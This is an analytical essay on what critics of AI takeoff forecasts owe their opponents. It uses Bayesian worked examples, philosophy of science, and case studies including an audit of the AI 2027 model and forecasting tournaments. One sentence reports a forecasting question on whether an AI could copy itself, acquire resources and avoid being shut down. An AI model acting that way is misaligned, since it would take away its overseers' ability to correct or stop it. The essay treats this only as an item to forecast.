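Anyone who says an argument fails has to read enough to describe it correctly. A reader called Emil objected on Häggström's blog that nothing in nature grows exponentially without limit. Häggström answered that no serious advocate thinks otherwise, and told him to read a debate on the subject between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Emil also asked why growth should hit its limits after the arrival of a superintelligent machine and not before, and Häggström agreed that this was an open problem. Emil's first objection failed because he hadn't read the other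 side, but he didn't need to read anything to ask a good question about timing.

A critic who says there is no data has to read widely, because the claim covers everything other people have written. Sumpter complained that it is difficult to provide evidence for something that is missing. That is true, but he could have listed the papers he searched and the measurements he expected to find in them.

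It is less obvious that a critic must say which premise fails. In *The burden of criticism*, the argumentation theorists van Laar and Krabbe (2011) discuss a conversation in which Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks, "Are you sure?" Bruce now has to defend his statement, but he can't tell from her question where to start. If she asks whether arsenic might be taking the place of phosphorus, he knows what to rule out. Van Laar and Krabbe conclude that a critic who merely doubts a claim breaks no rule by withholding the reason, but that the discussion goes better if the critic gives it.

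A critic owes more in two situations. The first is when she makes a claim of her own. Suppose Bruce says there is no life in a tube. If Wilma says there is, he may ask her to argue for it. If she only doubts his claim, asking her to prove the opposite is a fallacy that shifts the burden of proof. The second is when a critic withdraws something both sides had taken for granted. Thorstad, for example, grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human level. If he took that back halfway through a debate, he would owe an explanation, because his opponents had built their arguments on it.

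By these rules, Häggström's demand was fair only if Sumpter had called an explosion very unlikely, rather than just doubting the case for one. Häggström understandably mistook Sumpter's doubt for a denial, because Sumpter had said that a forecast like the Mesopotamian's had a "very low" probability and then compared the intelligence explosion to it. Once Sumpter clarified his position, he no longer had to argue that an explosion was unlikely, but he still had to justify calling other people's work nonsense.

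The philosopher Marcelo Dascal objects in a commentary on the paper that people in a dispute often just want to win, and then have no duty to help an opponent. That is true in a courtroom or an election, but people who argue about a takeoff usually say they want to know whether one is coming. Given that aim, an unspecified objection wastes everyone's time because nobody can answer it.

A critic who calls a takeoff improbable, or advises someone else on what to do about it, should give a probability. A range is often enough. If Sumpter had said "somewhere between 1% and 50%", he would have expressed his uncertainty and made clear that he wasn't dismissing the idea. A critic who only points out a mistake in an argument doesn't need to give a probability for its conclusion, just as an auditor can report that a company counted the same sale twice without knowing what the company is worth.

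No individual critic has to run a competing research programme. That would take years, and if people had to do it before pointing out mistakes, most mistakes would go unreported. It may still be a good idea for somebody to do this work, and some critics have produced their own forecasts and models. But an objection is just as good if the critic then goes back to studying collective behaviour, as Sumpter did.

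### Undercutting and rebutting objections

Whether criticism needs a rival theory depends partly on the kind of objection. The philosopher John Pollock divided objections into rebutting ones, which are reasons to think a conclusion false, and undercutting ones, which attack the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. In an example from his *Defeasible Reasoning*, you have seen many white swans and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, rebuts your conclusion by telling you that some aren't. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent, which undercuts what Herbert said. Simon's remark gives you no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident, but you no longer have a reason to give up your original belief.

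An undercutting objection moves the likelihood ratio of the evidence closer to 1. Suppose your prior for a takeoff is 1 in 20, so your odds are 1 to 19. An advocate shows you evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A critic then convinces you that the ratio is only 1.5. The odds are now 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. The critic has removed most of the increase without offering any theory of what will happen to AI.

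Undercutting can't take you any lower than where you started. Even if the critic shows that the evidence is worthless, with a ratio of exactly 1, your credence only returns to 5%. Getting below 5% takes a rebutting objection, meaning evidence that is more probable if there will be no takeoff. Suppose the critic has evidence that is five times as probable without a takeoff as with one:

| What the critic shows | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence in a takeoff |
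|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 34% |
| The advocate's evidence is weaker than it looked | 1.5 | 7% |
| There is separate evidence against a takeoff | 10/5 = 2 | 10% |
| Both | 1.5/5 = 0.3 | 1.6% |

Sumpter makes an undercutting objection when he asks what anyone can learn about flying bombers from a chariot. Presenting it as one would have been clearer, because "nonsense" sounds like a rebuttal, and an objection to the evidence can't by itself show that a forecast is nonsense.

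When the arguments on both sides are equally strong, they cancel out and leave the prior probability unchanged. If an advocate's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a skeptic's has a ratio of 1/10, a prior of 5% stays at 5%. Pollock describes someone in a windowless room who hears from Jones that it is raining and from Smith, who is just as reliable, that it isn't. He says this person should form no belief about the weather. That doesn't mean treating rain as 50% likely, because someone who knows the room is in a desert should still think it is probably dry.

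An undercutting objection also matters only to people who relied on the evidence it attacks. Someone who expects a takeoff because of trends in software has no less reason to expect it after Thorstad discredits Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. Scott Sturgeon criticizes Pollock on similar grounds. He says that undercutting objections work only together with beliefs about what one's other beliefs are based on, so they are fundamentally different from rebutting objections. Casullo (2016) rejects this and defends Pollock in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. Their disagreement does not affect the arithmetic above.

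### What an undercutting critic still has to say

A critic who lowers the likelihood ratio from 10 to 1.5 is still making a claim about the world. The ratio compares how probable the evidence is with and without a takeoff, so the critic must disagree with the advocate about at least one of those probabilities.

Suppose the evidence is several years of fast AI progress. The advocate thinks such progress has an 80% chance of happening if a takeoff is coming and an 8% chance if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 10. The critic accepts the 80% but says companies could easily produce fast progress by buying more chips, even if no takeoff follows. For the ratio to be 1.5, the chance of such progress without a takeoff must be about 53%, since 0.8/0.53 is about 1.5.

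The critic can get this figure from one ordinary alternative. Suppose that, if there is no takeoff, there is a 63% chance that AI is on a path of steady progress, which would produce the evidence 80% of the time. In the remaining 37% of cases, the advocate's 8% applies. The chance of the evidence without a takeoff is then:

0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.08 = 0.53

A critic must mention an alternative and say roughly how likely it is. One sentence is enough, such as "companies will buy more chips and progress will stay steady." An advocate can argue with that, for example by pointing out that the chips will run out. A critic who refuses to say what would happen without a takeoff can't claim that the evidence is weak, because nobody can tell whether evidence is surprising without some idea of what to expect.

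This makes it harder to criticise a hypothesis that has already made many successful predictions. Suppose the singularity hypothesis had correctly predicted ten separate results, each twice as probable if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. The combined ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024, enough to raise the prior of 1 in 20 to 98%. To bring that ratio back down to 1.5, a critic would have to find another explanation that made nearly all ten results likely, which would effectively be a rival theory.

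### Why philosophers of science ask for a replacement

Thomas Kuhn made a respectable case for demanding an alternative in "The Response to Crisis", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn called the framework of theories and methods that a scientific community shares a paradigm. He argued that even when some observations contradict a paradigm, scientists don't abandon it until they have another to replace it. "To reject one paradigm without simultaneously substituting another is to reject science itself," he wrote. He thought doing so reflects badly on the scientist, not on the paradigm.

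The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to combine Kuhn's ideas with Popper's emphasis on falsification. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he held that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of laws that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they may revise. If a prediction fails, they change something in the belt. So for Lakatos, whether people regard a theory as refuted depends partly on whether they have a better programme to move to. But he was less hostile to criticism than Kuhn. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos says that Kuhn's view makes criticism "anathema" in normal times.

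Both accounts describe a real feature of scientific work. A physicist who gives up a theory with a few known errors, without a replacement, has no theory to use for designing experiments or making calculations. Economists make the same point when they say that it takes a model to beat a model. A central bank has to forecast inflation every quarter, and a flawed model may be more useful for that than a list of the model's flaws.

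None of this gives the singularity hypothesis much protection. Kuhn's rule applies only once a field has found its first paradigm, and Häggström described the study of intelligence explosions as a young area that had made only some initial attempts, so a critic can reject those attempts without rejecting science. Critics of Kuhn also deny that his rule always holds for mature sciences. On their reading, astronomers in the Copernican revolution, his most discussed example, gave up on an old system before they had a successor.

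Lakatos's account helps advocates even less. He thought a research programme deserved loyalty while it was progressing, meaning that it predicted new facts and some of those predictions proved correct. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and none was. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030. A forecast of a single event can't build up a record of successful predictions as a theory of planetary motion can, so advocates would have to predict intermediate steps, such as how much each new model speeds up research.

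Kuhn and Lakatos were also describing when scientists should stop *using* a theory, which is a separate question from how probable the theory is. An engineer may know that a formula is false and keep using it because it is accurate enough for bridges. A rule for when to stop using a theory therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a takeoff will happen.

The economists' saying works better for planning. If a government has to decide how many power plants to build for data centres, it needs some forecast, and a critic who discredits one without suggesting another hasn't told the government what to do. But a simple model is nearly always available, such as extending the recent trend or using the prior. In 1960, a critic of von Foerster's population curve could have said that it must fail because it predicts infinitely many people in 2026. The critic would have been right without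 a theory of population, and would have needed one only to predict how many people there would be instead.

### The no-alternatives argument

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) goes further and treats the lack of a rival as evidence that a theory is right. It is meant for theories like string theory, whose characteristic predictions are far beyond what any experiment can test. Physicists sometimes trust such a theory because they have looked hard for another that fits the same data and found none.

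The argument is that if a theory has few possible alternatives, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory is more likely to be correct. So a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that there are few, which raises the probability that the theory is correct. Dawid and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search always gives the theory some support unless one is certain that the number of alternatives is infinite. By "correct" they mean only that the theory agrees with all past and future observations.

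Suppose there is a 30% chance that a theory has few alternatives, in which case it is 80% likely to be correct, and a 70% chance that it has many, in which case it is 10% likely to be correct. Its overall probability is 31%. Suppose also that a long search for alternatives has a 90% chance of finding none if there are few, but only a 30% chance if there are many. If the search finds none, the theory's probability rises to 49%. If hardly anyone has looked, finding none is nearly certain either way. With chances of 98% and 95%, for example, the theory's probability stays at about 31%.

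Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search for rival theories can also mean that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. The failure may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. They suggest using the research programme's record to judge how much the failure supports the theory. If similar theories have often made correct predictions, there are probably few alternatives that the field has missed. Particle physicists had such a record when they became confident, decades before the experiment, that they would find some version of the Higgs mechanism.

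Other philosophers have questioned the argument. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that it assumes the number of alternatives doesn't depend on the problem's complexity, and proves a more general version of the theorem. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, says that it can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept non-empirical support. Tushar Menon has argued that it provides significant support only if people choose implausible priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field.

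Even if Dawid is right, the no-alternatives argument gives very little support to the claim that a takeoff will happen. The argument requires a successful field, but the study of intelligence explosions has few confirmed predictions. It also requires that a search for alternatives has found none, but alternatives to a takeoff are easy to find. AI progress may stay steady, or AI may speed up research for a while before progress levels off. Both fit the existing data about as well as a takeoff does. A critic doesn't have to develop either into a detailed theory to show that the argument's conditions aren't met.

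There may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus, 2009) discusses Kyle Stanford's "problem of unconceived alternatives", which is based on the observation that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine theories that their successors accepted. If physicists with centuries of data have this trouble, AI forecasters are likely to have it too. This should also worry a skeptic who is confident that progress will be steady.

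### What silence from critics proves

Advocates sometimes point out that nobody has refuted their argument. How much this proves depends on how many people have tried. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that no "field" of experts studies his claims about transformative AI, so the claims neither contradict an expert consensus nor have the support of one. He thought the stakes were too high to ignore the claims for that reason, and added that his forecasts were broadly consistent with the best available survey of AI researchers.

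Suppose an argument for a takeoff has a hidden flaw, and each person who studies it carefully has a 2% chance of finding the flaw and publishing it. If 200 people study the argument independently, the chance that none of them publishes the flaw is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. If only five people study it, the chance is about 90%. Suppose also that nobody would publish a refutation of a sound argument. The absence of a published refutation then has a likelihood ratio of about 57 in favor of the argument if 200 people have studied it, but only about 1.1 if five have. Someone who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 98% in the first case and 53% in the second.

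In 2013 the number was probably closer to five. Häggström estimated that climate research received at least a thousand times as much funding as research on the intelligence explosion, and probably much more. He worked on the subject in his spare time, and wrote that even Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had no stable long-term funding. Most scientists who thought the arguments were bad had no reason to spend months writing a reply. Sumpter wrote one because Häggström invited him to, and returned to his own research after four days.

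More researchers study the question now, including some of the best-known people in AI, so an argument that withstands criticism today has been tested more thoroughly than one that did so in 2013. But many of these researchers work for AI companies or have themselves argued for years that AI is dangerous, and they may share assumptions that none of them thinks to check. If so, 200 of them may provide much less scrutiny than 200 independent readers would.

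Skeptics can't infer much from experts' silence. If most computer scientists have never written about the intelligence explosion, they may think the idea is absurd, or they may never have thought about it. An expert in training neural networks knows a great deal about what current systems can do, but predicting how quickly AI would improve once it did the research itself requires other knowledge too.

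## What research critics have produced, and what it changed

Critics of takeoff forecasts don't owe anyone a research programme, but some have done a lot of research. One checked the model behind a famous forecast, two wrote a rival account of AI's future, and several joined a forecasting project with people who fear an AI catastrophe. Their work shows what such research can change and what it requires of them.

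### An audit without a rival forecast

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a statistical model that forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal went through the model's equations and its roughly 300 lines of code.

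The model extends METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. In the version titotal objected to most, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months:

horizon after t months = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

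This formula gives a horizon of about two months of work after 30 months, and more than 200 years of work after 40 months. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

Because the curve is so steep near the end, other assumptions hardly matter. One of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought ten years. The second threshold is 80 times the first, but the curve reaches it less than eight months later. The 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon either. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

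The 10% figure greatly affects the result, yet the original model included no uncertainty about it. titotal found little support for it in the data. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months of work. Six interpretations of the same data gave arrival times for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never.

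The code also contained a mistake. In the model, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 in 2025 and by about 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived, with interpolated values in between. When titotal ran the model backwards, the multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 and answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It agreed that the speed-up calculation had a bug. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, whereas the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With further corrections from the authors and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median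 in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, which titotal had shown supported the opposite conclusion. They admitted that a graph they had circulated didn't come from the model, and they removed a step that extrapolated scores on a test of AI research skills. titotal had noticed that the simulation never used this extrapolation, because the forecasters entered their own dates instead. The critique at first wrongly said that the write-up left those dates out, and titotal later retracted the claim.

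The authors didn't concede the point about the shape of the curve. They now think the 45% weight they gave faster-than-exponential growth was too low. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at every coding task would have an infinite horizon, because the horizon is measured by how long people take. If a finite amount of effort can produce such an AI, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point.

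This argument is valid, but a skeptic may doubt that such an AI is within reach, and the argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Lifland estimated how much harder or easier each doubling would be without checking what his answers implied. They implied that the model's curve is too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

The authors have a better reply about the starting horizon, which is that a model starting from a lower horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. If the horizon were 15 seconds, for example, the same curve would give a first doubling of about 8.4 months and reach infinity after 84 months instead of 45. This makes the model consistent, but it doesn't justify the 10%.

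### Whether the audit needed a forecast of its own

titotal ended with "I am not going to propose an alternate model", because any alternative would probably be shaky too. In his first reply, Lifland called the AI 2027 model the best available, "unfortunately", and challenged others to do better, while adding that criticism alone was also helpful. The longer reply argues that people have to act on some view of when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting that AGI won't make the degree worthless, even if they never put a number on it. The alternative to a model is "vibes", and the authors think vibes with a model are better than vibes alone.

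Commenters had the same argument. Ben West asked which less shoddy model he should use for his decisions. Gregory Lewis pointed out that titotal had instead advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding ones that would go badly wrong if a forecast failed. Lifland mostly agreed with this advice, but said it is hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. A plan that works if AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years may be a poor one if there is a 20% chance of it by 2030.

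Lifland is right about planning, but finding the bug didn't require a rival forecast. A flawed model can also be worse than none if people trust it more than they would trust a guess. Another commenter mentioned *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet.

titotal did make one claim that needs more support than the audit provides. The conclusion expresses confidence that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself without extra chips, won't work. Finding errors in a timeline model doesn't establish this.

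Audits can move forecasts in either direction. According to the AI Futures Project's reply, fixing an error in a takeoff model of Davidson's brought its median date for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, examined a skeptical forecast by Ted Sanders and found that it put the computing cost of running transformative AI eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which he thought was far too high. Both sides' models contain guesses that can shift the answer by years, and publishing those guesses makes them much easier to correct.

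### A rival account

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who called AI risk estimates "pseudo-quantification", have offered an alternative to the takeoff story. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over several decades. They separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the technology. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in the economy.

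Safety is one of these limits. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect sepsis before the doctor does. Learning in the real world is slow for similar reasons. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because they can't safely learn through millions of crashes.

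Organisations also take time to change. Electricity made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains began only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor find signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

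This is good evidence about hospitals and factories but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a single company. An AI company doesn't need outside permission to use its own model for research, and it can adopt the model much faster than a factory owner can rebuild a factory. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If that is roughly right, adoption there was far faster than electrification. Diffusion bears more on the last part of the singularity hypothesis, that human history changes fundamentally, because that requires AI to affect the world outside the laboratory.

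In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for real-world data. Thorstad makes the same argument about different bottlenecks. It is a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much slower. They also admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

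### What the rival account predicts

The most distinctive prediction is that the economy will change over decades even if AI methods improve very quickly. Someone who expects a takeoff to transform the world soon afterwards has to predict much faster economic change. People on the two sides can therefore agree about test scores and still disagree about how many working hours AI will take over.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, since their argument never depended on capabilities hitting a wall. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt it. They are consistent about this, but it means that a long run of failed predictions about AI's capabilities would also be weak evidence against their main thesis.

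Narayanan and Kapoor make two narrower predictions that are easier to check: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the *AI 2027* story, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were comparing AI with teams of experts who have good tools, rather than unaided brains, and that some events are so unpredictable that extra computation won't help. A tournament between such teams and AI could test the first prediction. The second is harder to test because people will disagree about whether, say, a donation to charity is against the donor's interests.

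A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports another test from an interview with Narayanan, who said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The test gives clear dates but doesn't specify how often the assistant may fail.

Otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor avoid dates and probabilities. When the *AI 2027* team asked them to describe the world in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025, and they declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because so much depends on what people and governments choose. This is reasonable for a historian of technology, but a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a takeoff needs more, because "decades" might mean a 1% chance of one by 2040 or a 20% chance.

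### Replies and common ground

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if this is so, it has no bearing on whether the speed limits exist.

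At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They published their findings in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups expected AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet might fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

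The agreement makes the dispute harder to settle soon, because events that both groups expect can't support one view over the other. The groups said they were working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 more years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario. They attributed the change to events since then and to improvements in their model, so criticism probably accounts for some of it, but nobody has said how much.

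### Skeptics and worried experts working together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more formal approach, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

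The project was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not how fast a takeoff would be. These are separate questions, since a person can expect a rapid takeoff that goes well, or a catastrophe without a rapid takeoff. The project's results also predate most of the evidence about AI doing AI research.

Over eight weeks of argument, the skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from about 25% to 20%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. The skeptics' actual change over the eight weeks corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2.

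Sanders, a member of the skeptical group, thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who predicts a break with the historical record. A participant who starts from that record needs a great deal of evidence before accepting even a 5% chance of catastrophe. Someone who starts from the idea that people are about to share the planet with more capable machines will ask for evidence that this is safe, so the two can understand an argument equally well and still disagree widely about the risk.

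The participants didn't expect events to settle the matter quickly either. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would report before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer timescale. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

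### How the forecasts have turned out

The institute had held an earlier tournament with similar forecasters in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up, compares their predictions with results. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts had estimated 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests.

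The result favors the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a ratio of 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7. This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less when they say AI won't be able to do something soon, but a much weaker reason to reject their 0.12% estimate, because AI can be good at mathematics without killing anyone. The follow-up found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts and how dangerous they thought AI was.

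The institute now regularly surveys a larger panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under its demanding definition, AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives by 2100, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Together these figures suggest roughly a 40% chance by mid-century.

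Superforecasters are therefore no longer the group predicting later dates for AGI, although a survey of those dates can't show whether a rapid takeoff would follow. The forecasts may still be too cautious. Another of the institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

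### What the work changed

| | Changed a model | Changed anyone's credence | Made a checkable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| titotal's audit | Yes, with one bug worth nine months | Probably, though events also played a part | No |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | No | Reassured readers who already leaned that way | Yes, on forecasting, persuasion and the pace of economic change |
| The 2023 collaboration | No | Very slightly | Yes, on questions that resolve by 2030 |

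The audit changed the most, although it contained no forecast and covered only one part of *AI 2027*. Both sides can recognise a bug, whatever they think about takeoffs, whereas a rival worldview gives its opponents nothing so definite to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay gave a supporting framework to people in charge of AI strategy in various industries who had been second-guessing similar views because of the hype.

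But auditing a forecast doesn't produce a prediction to replace it. If AI takes over most office work by 2032, titotal's criticism of the equations will still be correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong. To learn which view of AI is right, we need critics who make predictions that could prove wrong as well as critics who find errors.

### Who can afford to do it

titotal did the audit in spare time, and it came out almost as long as the document it criticised. The AI Futures Project has staff who work on forecasts, and its website had almost a million visitors within a few weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who could turn their essay into a book project, and they decided to spend more time on the subject only after the essay became the most influential thing either had done. The Forecasting Research Institute has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, the funder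 that Karnofsky helped run. So money from people who worry about AI has paid for some of the best evidence of what skeptics believe, but a skeptic who wants to spend a year on a rival model has fewer obvious places to apply.

Interest in the subject has a similar effect. Suppose 200 people could build a good model of AI progress, and half of them think a takeoff is likely enough to take seriously. If 20% of that half build a model, but only 2% of the others do because they think the question is a waste of time, advocates will produce 20 models and skeptics two. A reader who counted models would think informed opinion was ten to one in favor of taking a takeoff seriously, when it was evenly split.

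The scarcity of skeptical models is therefore very weak evidence that skeptics have no case. It doesn't help the skeptics either, because it leaves no model for others to check. Advocates who want better criticism can pay for it, as the AI Futures Project did when it spent $1,000 on bounties for titotal and Johnson, whose corrections account for most of a 27-month change in its median. But bounties like these reward people for finding errors in the advocates' own models, and a skeptic would need far more than $500 to build a separate one.
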